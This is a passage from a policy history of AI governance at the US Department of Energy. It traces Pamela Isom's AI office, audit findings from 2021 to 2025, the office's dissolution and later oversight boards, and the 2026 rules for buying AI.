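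Isom's best reply is that she wanted independent testing before a system went into use and monitoring for harm afterward, alongside human review. In the solar example, a verification team would have found that the model predicted installations accurately, as its specification required. A validation team that understood the purpose would have asked who would benefit. Annual monitoring could then have detected a widening gap between the neighborhoods, if someone had decided in advance to measure it.

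This combination is fairly close to what Green recommends. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it and show evidence that the proposed form of human oversight works. The public could then review and approve the agency's reasons. Independent verification teams could have supplied much of the evidence, and they could have tested the reviewers as well as the model, for instance by planting errors and counting how many the reviewers caught. Isom proposed nothing like the public review.

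In its later policy on generative AI, the Department of Energy calls human oversight "paramount", requires users to validate what the tools produce, and makes them ultimately responsible for the accuracy of any output they rely on. That is sensible advice for someone drafting a memo, but it relies on users to catch mistakes, which the radiologists found so difficult. Isom's plan for outside testers would have taken some of that burden off users if the testers had the authority to hold back a system that failed. She did not say who would give them that authority, although the council's two chairs could have done so for the offices they ran.

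## Isom's departure, the end of the office and what survived

Isom left DOE on 9 September 2022, 25 days after the department released the AI Risk Management Playbook to the public. A spokesperson told MeriTalk that DOE had not announced who would fill the post.

She then founded IsAdvice & Consulting and is its chief executive. According to her profile on the website of AAFEA, an association for African American federal executives, she advises clients on "safer, ethical business strategy" and works on algorithmic systems to advance equity, opportunity and sustainability.

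### The auditors' findings, 2021 to 2023

DOE's inspector general reviewed the department's AI work every November, so the start of Isom's tenure can be compared with its aftermath. In November 2021, seven months after she became acting director, the inspector general called DOE's investment in AI "largely uncoordinated" and its approach "balkanized". Most of the evidence dated from 2019 and 2020, so this is better treated as a baseline than as a judgment of Isom.

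DOE headquarters had an incomplete picture of the department's AI work. In November 2019, AITO told a committee of DOE's research leaders that the department's AI spending had risen from $102.8 million in fiscal 2019 to an estimated $161.9 million in fiscal 2020. The figures left out AI research that the national laboratories funded from their own research budgets or with outside partners. AITO had found almost 300 projects but thought they were about half of the total, and it set up the AI Exchange to find the rest. By 2021 the committee no longer existed, so DOE had lost one of the few places where its research leaders regularly discussed such investments.

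A year later, ten weeks after Isom left, the DOE Office of Inspector General changed "uncoordinated" to "fragmented" in a passage that was otherwise much the same, so the new word is not much evidence of progress. The list of achievements had grown, however, and now included an AI strategy for fiscal 2022 to 2025, which AITO had prepared with 15 program offices and 11 laboratories. The inspector general still repeated the previous year's statement that DOE would need "a coherent, enterprise-wide strategy". The new strategy may have fallen short of that, or the office may not have updated the sentence.

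The DOE Office of Inspector General gave Isom's office more credit in its November 2023 review. It listed the playbook as progress and reported that the AI Exchange had captured over 1,800 projects. The Exchange also held more than 530 "use cases", meaning particular tasks for which DOE used or planned to use AI. The department had made more than 180 of these use cases public. The number of projects was six times the 2019 figure, but DOE's AI work had probably not grown sixfold, since AITO believed it had missed half the projects in the first count.

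On governance, the same review found "little enterprise level clarity" about the frameworks and policies DOE would need to manage AI across the department. Many of DOE's efforts had broad goals but no clear plan for carrying them out, which made progress hard to measure. Isom had been gone for 14 months by then, so her successors share the responsibility, but her program plan had the same weakness.

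The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined a narrower question in *Artificial Intelligence* (December 2023). It checked whether 23 civilian agencies had met federal requirements on AI, using their lists of AI uses for fiscal 2022. Only five agencies had provided complete information for every use. GAO told 15 agencies, including DOE, to correct their lists. DOE agreed and promised to finish by the end of 2024, and GAO still listed the recommendation as open in the middle of that year.

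DOE did better on Executive Order 13960. GAO told at least six other agencies, including the Departments of Commerce and Homeland Security, to write a plan for making their AI systems comply with the order or retiring them. It made no such recommendation to DOE, where AITO had been responsible for this work. This is only modest evidence in the office's favor, because an agency can have a satisfactory plan and still run systems that violate the order.

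### The five goals, one by one

Isom's 2021 program plan set five goals for the period to September 2022. The table compares them with what the public record shows.

| Goal | Result | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Responsible and trustworthy AI | Partly delivered | AITO published the playbook and expanded the AI Exchange. There is no public trace of results from the planned competitions or of the guidelines for protecting conversational AI. |
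| 2. Department-wide strategy | Partly delivered | AITO coordinated a strategy for fiscal 2022 to 2025, but in 2023 DOE still had no detailed roadmap. |
| 3. AI council | Partly delivered | DOE created a council, with far fewer members than Isom had proposed. There is no public trace of its decisions. |
| 4. Partnerships | Partly delivered | AITO joined interagency groups and helped form international collaborations. There is no public trace of the promised framework. |
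| 5. Training | Partly delivered | AITO trained DOE managers and practitioners. There is no public trace of results from its outreach to regions and groups with little access to AI jobs. |

AITO partly delivered its goals, to widely varying degrees. The first came closest to completion, probably because a small staff could write a catalogue and maintain a database largely by itself. A strategy depended on program offices changing how they spent money, which AITO could not make them do. For such a small office, AITO did reasonably well to leave some work behind for each goal.

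The missing guidelines on conversational AI were unfortunate, because ChatGPT came out less than three months after Isom left. DOE's chief information officer didn't issue a reference guide on generative AI until August 2023, so staff had no departmental guide to this new kind of tool for most of a year.

### DOE dissolves the office

In its November 2023 review, the inspector general reported that DOE intended to give AITO more employees and move it into the Office of Science. DOE instead dissolved the office around the end of the year. A spokesperson confirmed the closure to FedScoop, which reported in *Energy Artificial Intelligence and Technology Office’s work transferred to other agency subgroups* that much of the work would go to the Office of Science and the chief information officer.

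The immediate cause was President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which directed DOE to establish an office to coordinate AI and other critical technologies across its programs and laboratories. DOE launched the Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies that December, according to the department's *DOE’s Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies* (2024). Its director, Helena Fu, also became the department's chief AI officer. The new office handled AI alongside other technologies, such as biotechnology and semiconductors.

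Responsibility for trustworthy AI passed to Bridget Carper, the new "responsible AI official." Carper was the deputy chief information officer for architecture, engineering, technology and innovation, the post Isom had held before she moved to AITO.

Isom had been in charge of both promoting AI and making it trustworthy, and DOE now gave these jobs to different people. One argument for the split was that a chief information officer reviews technology purchases and oversees cybersecurity, so a program office would find that official's objections harder to ignore than AITO's advice. The drawback was that AI policy now depended on cooperation between at least three offices, in a department whose inspector general had just complained about a lack of clarity.

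The council and the playbook lasted for a while after the office that had run them ended. DOE's 2024 compliance plan kept the AI Advancement Council and promised to update the playbook. GovCIO Media's *Energy Leaders Eye Next Phase of AI*, written after Biden's order, had already reported that the department expected to release its "second playbook soon", though that may have been a different document.

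The DOE Office of Inspector General kept AI on its list of management challenges in November 2024. In a separate audit, covered in FedScoop's *Watchdog says DOE needs to improve data analytics*, it recommended that DOE begin using AI in its Office of Intelligence and Counterintelligence. The director of that office had been one of the council's five members.

### A new board and a different playbook

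In October 2025, the Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence Compliance Plan* made an AI Governance Board the "principal forum" for coordinating AI across the department. The board has apparently replaced the AI Advancement Council, since their duties are similar and the plan does not mention the council.

The deputy secretary chairs the board, and the chief AI officer is vice-chair. Other members come from the offices responsible for cybersecurity, data, budgets, law, privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, among others. This membership is closer to the broad council Isom proposed in 2021 than to the one she got. The national laboratories still have no vote. Their staff can give individual advice, but only federal employees can be members. The board must meet at least once a year, which is infrequent for a body meant to settle policy disputes about a fast-moving technology.

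The new system also includes a way to stop a project, at least for "high-impact" AI. These are systems whose output is a main basis for decisions that seriously affect, for example, people's rights, their safety or critical infrastructure. A working group has written a checklist for identifying them. The chief information officer's staff ask for the completed checklist when they review an AI purchase, and each office reports its high-impact uses once a year. Whoever is responsible for such a system must put a minimum set of risk controls in place. If they cannot, DOE may have to end the use unless the chief AI officer grants a waiver.

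Isom's plan gave AITO no comparable power. Reporting is the weak point, because DOE relies heavily on offices to identify their own high-impact systems. A team that uses AI to spot worn parts in a coal plant might consider it a maintenance tool and never report it, even though a missed crack could injure someone. The purchasing review might catch the system if the team bought it, but probably not if the team wrote the software itself.

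DOE has also moved many decisions about risk to lower levels. The Department of Energy's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), approved that December, requires each part of the department to assess its own AI needs. Leaders must let officials "at the lowest appropriate level" accept the risks of a use, so that DOE can deploy generative AI more quickly. An official close to a project understands it best, but is also likely to want it to go ahead. Isom's planned teams of independent testers would have been a useful check on these decisions.

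The playbook fared worse than the council. DOE's compliance plan does not mention it, despite a promise a year earlier to update it. The department says it will draw on NIST's AI RMF Playbook instead. This makes sense for an agency that has to follow government-wide rules, and NIST is better placed to keep a general guide up to date. But DOE staff lose a tool designed for their department.

The AI Exchange is missing from the plan too. Offices now submit their AI uses through a general system for information requests, which checks entries for errors and requires approval first. DOE still produces a list of these uses every year, as it has since 2021, when Isom took over.

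A companion document, the Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2025), makes governance and risk management one of six initiatives, alongside computing infrastructure, data, research, workforce and resource tracking. It acknowledges "persistent data silos", much the same problem the Secretary of Energy Advisory Board identified in 2020.

The strategy also includes a test facility at Lawrence Livermore, run by DOE's energy cybersecurity office, that comes close to the independent testing Isom wanted. Its staff check AI models for vulnerabilities, suitability for critical energy uses and resistance to attack, including the adversarial attacks that the playbook warned about. They do this before anyone relies on the models to run the grid. The facility covers only part of DOE's work, and there is no sign that it grew out of Isom's task force.

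### The inspector general's 2025 finding

Two months later, the DOE Office of Inspector General wrote that the department "should establish a comprehensive governance framework" for new technologies such as AI. MeriTalk reported this as a finding that DOE "lacks an enterprise-wide framework". MeriTalk's wording is a little stronger than the original, but the inference is fair because a recommendation to establish a framework implies that none exists.

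The finding may have been slightly out of date. In December the inspector general reported that DOE was "currently developing" its AI strategy and compliance plan, but both are dated October, and another part of the same report discusses the finished strategy. The inspector general did not assess the new governance board. The criticism is therefore stronger evidence about the years before October 2025 than about the system DOE had just set up.

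Staff losses are a more practical reason to doubt the new system. DOE lost more than 3,500 of its 15,705 federal employees in 2025, over a fifth, through resignations, retirements and other personnel actions. The board, its working groups and the annual survey of AI uses all depend on federal staff having time for them.

### AITO returns as a superintelligence project

By late 2025, DOE had revived the name of Isom's office, AITO, for a different purpose. On its website, DOE described AITO's mission as establishing a "Scientific Superintelligence (SSI) Lab" to speed up American science.

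The new AITO plans to collect and clean data from the 17 national laboratories and use the data to train foundation models, large AI models that people can adapt to many tasks. It also wants to work with leading AI companies and is exploring a "self-driving lab" that would generate new data. The page lists four staff, led by Ritankar Das, a founder of AI companies. The other three include former employees of the driverless-car company Waymo and the AI company DeepMind.

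The page doesn't mention risk, ethics or trust, which Isom put first. But the project responds to the 2020 advisory board better than her plan did in one respect, because its first task is to bring the laboratories' data together.

It is hard to tell how much of an office AITO is. The contact details on the page are for "The Office of Placeholder", at the address of DOE's energy efficiency office. The October 2025 strategy lists 19 parts of the department working on AI, and AITO is not among them.

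### Isom's themes in the 2026 purchasing rules

Executive Order 13960, the basis for much of Isom's work, is still part of DOE's rules. The department cites it in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter of 8 May to the officials who sign its contracts. In the letter, DOE defines "responsible AI" and "trustworthy AI", notes that people often use the terms interchangeably, and calls responsible AI "a paramount concern" in federal purchasing. It refers readers to NIST's framework for guidance on managing risk.

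Much of what the playbook only recommended is now a condition of buying AI. Before DOE asks for bids, the office that wants the system must assess its effects on civil rights, privacy and cybersecurity, and decide how people will oversee it and how to test it for bias. The chief AI officer must approve any high-impact system in writing. DOE must then test the system for accuracy, bias and security before use and keep monitoring it afterward, as Isom had urged in 2022.

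The letter also contains a newer idea of bias. Its definition of algorithmic bias covers Isom's concern about AI that treats communities unfairly. But the letter's main purpose is to carry out President Trump's July 2025 order on "woke AI", which requires language models to be truthful and ideologically neutral. A vendor that violates these principles can lose its contract. A model could satisfy both and still put a poor neighborhood last in line for a power upgrade, so testing for the older kind of bias remains necessary.

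The largest gap is in who must follow the rules. The letter does not apply to management and operating contracts, under which outside organizations run most of the national laboratories. DOE says the policy is difficult to apply to research and that further guidance will follow. Systems used for national security are also exempt, although DOE encourages their owners to follow the rules where practicable. Under this letter, a laboratory training a model to help run the power grid does not yet have to complete the impact assessment required of a headquarters office that buys a chatbot.
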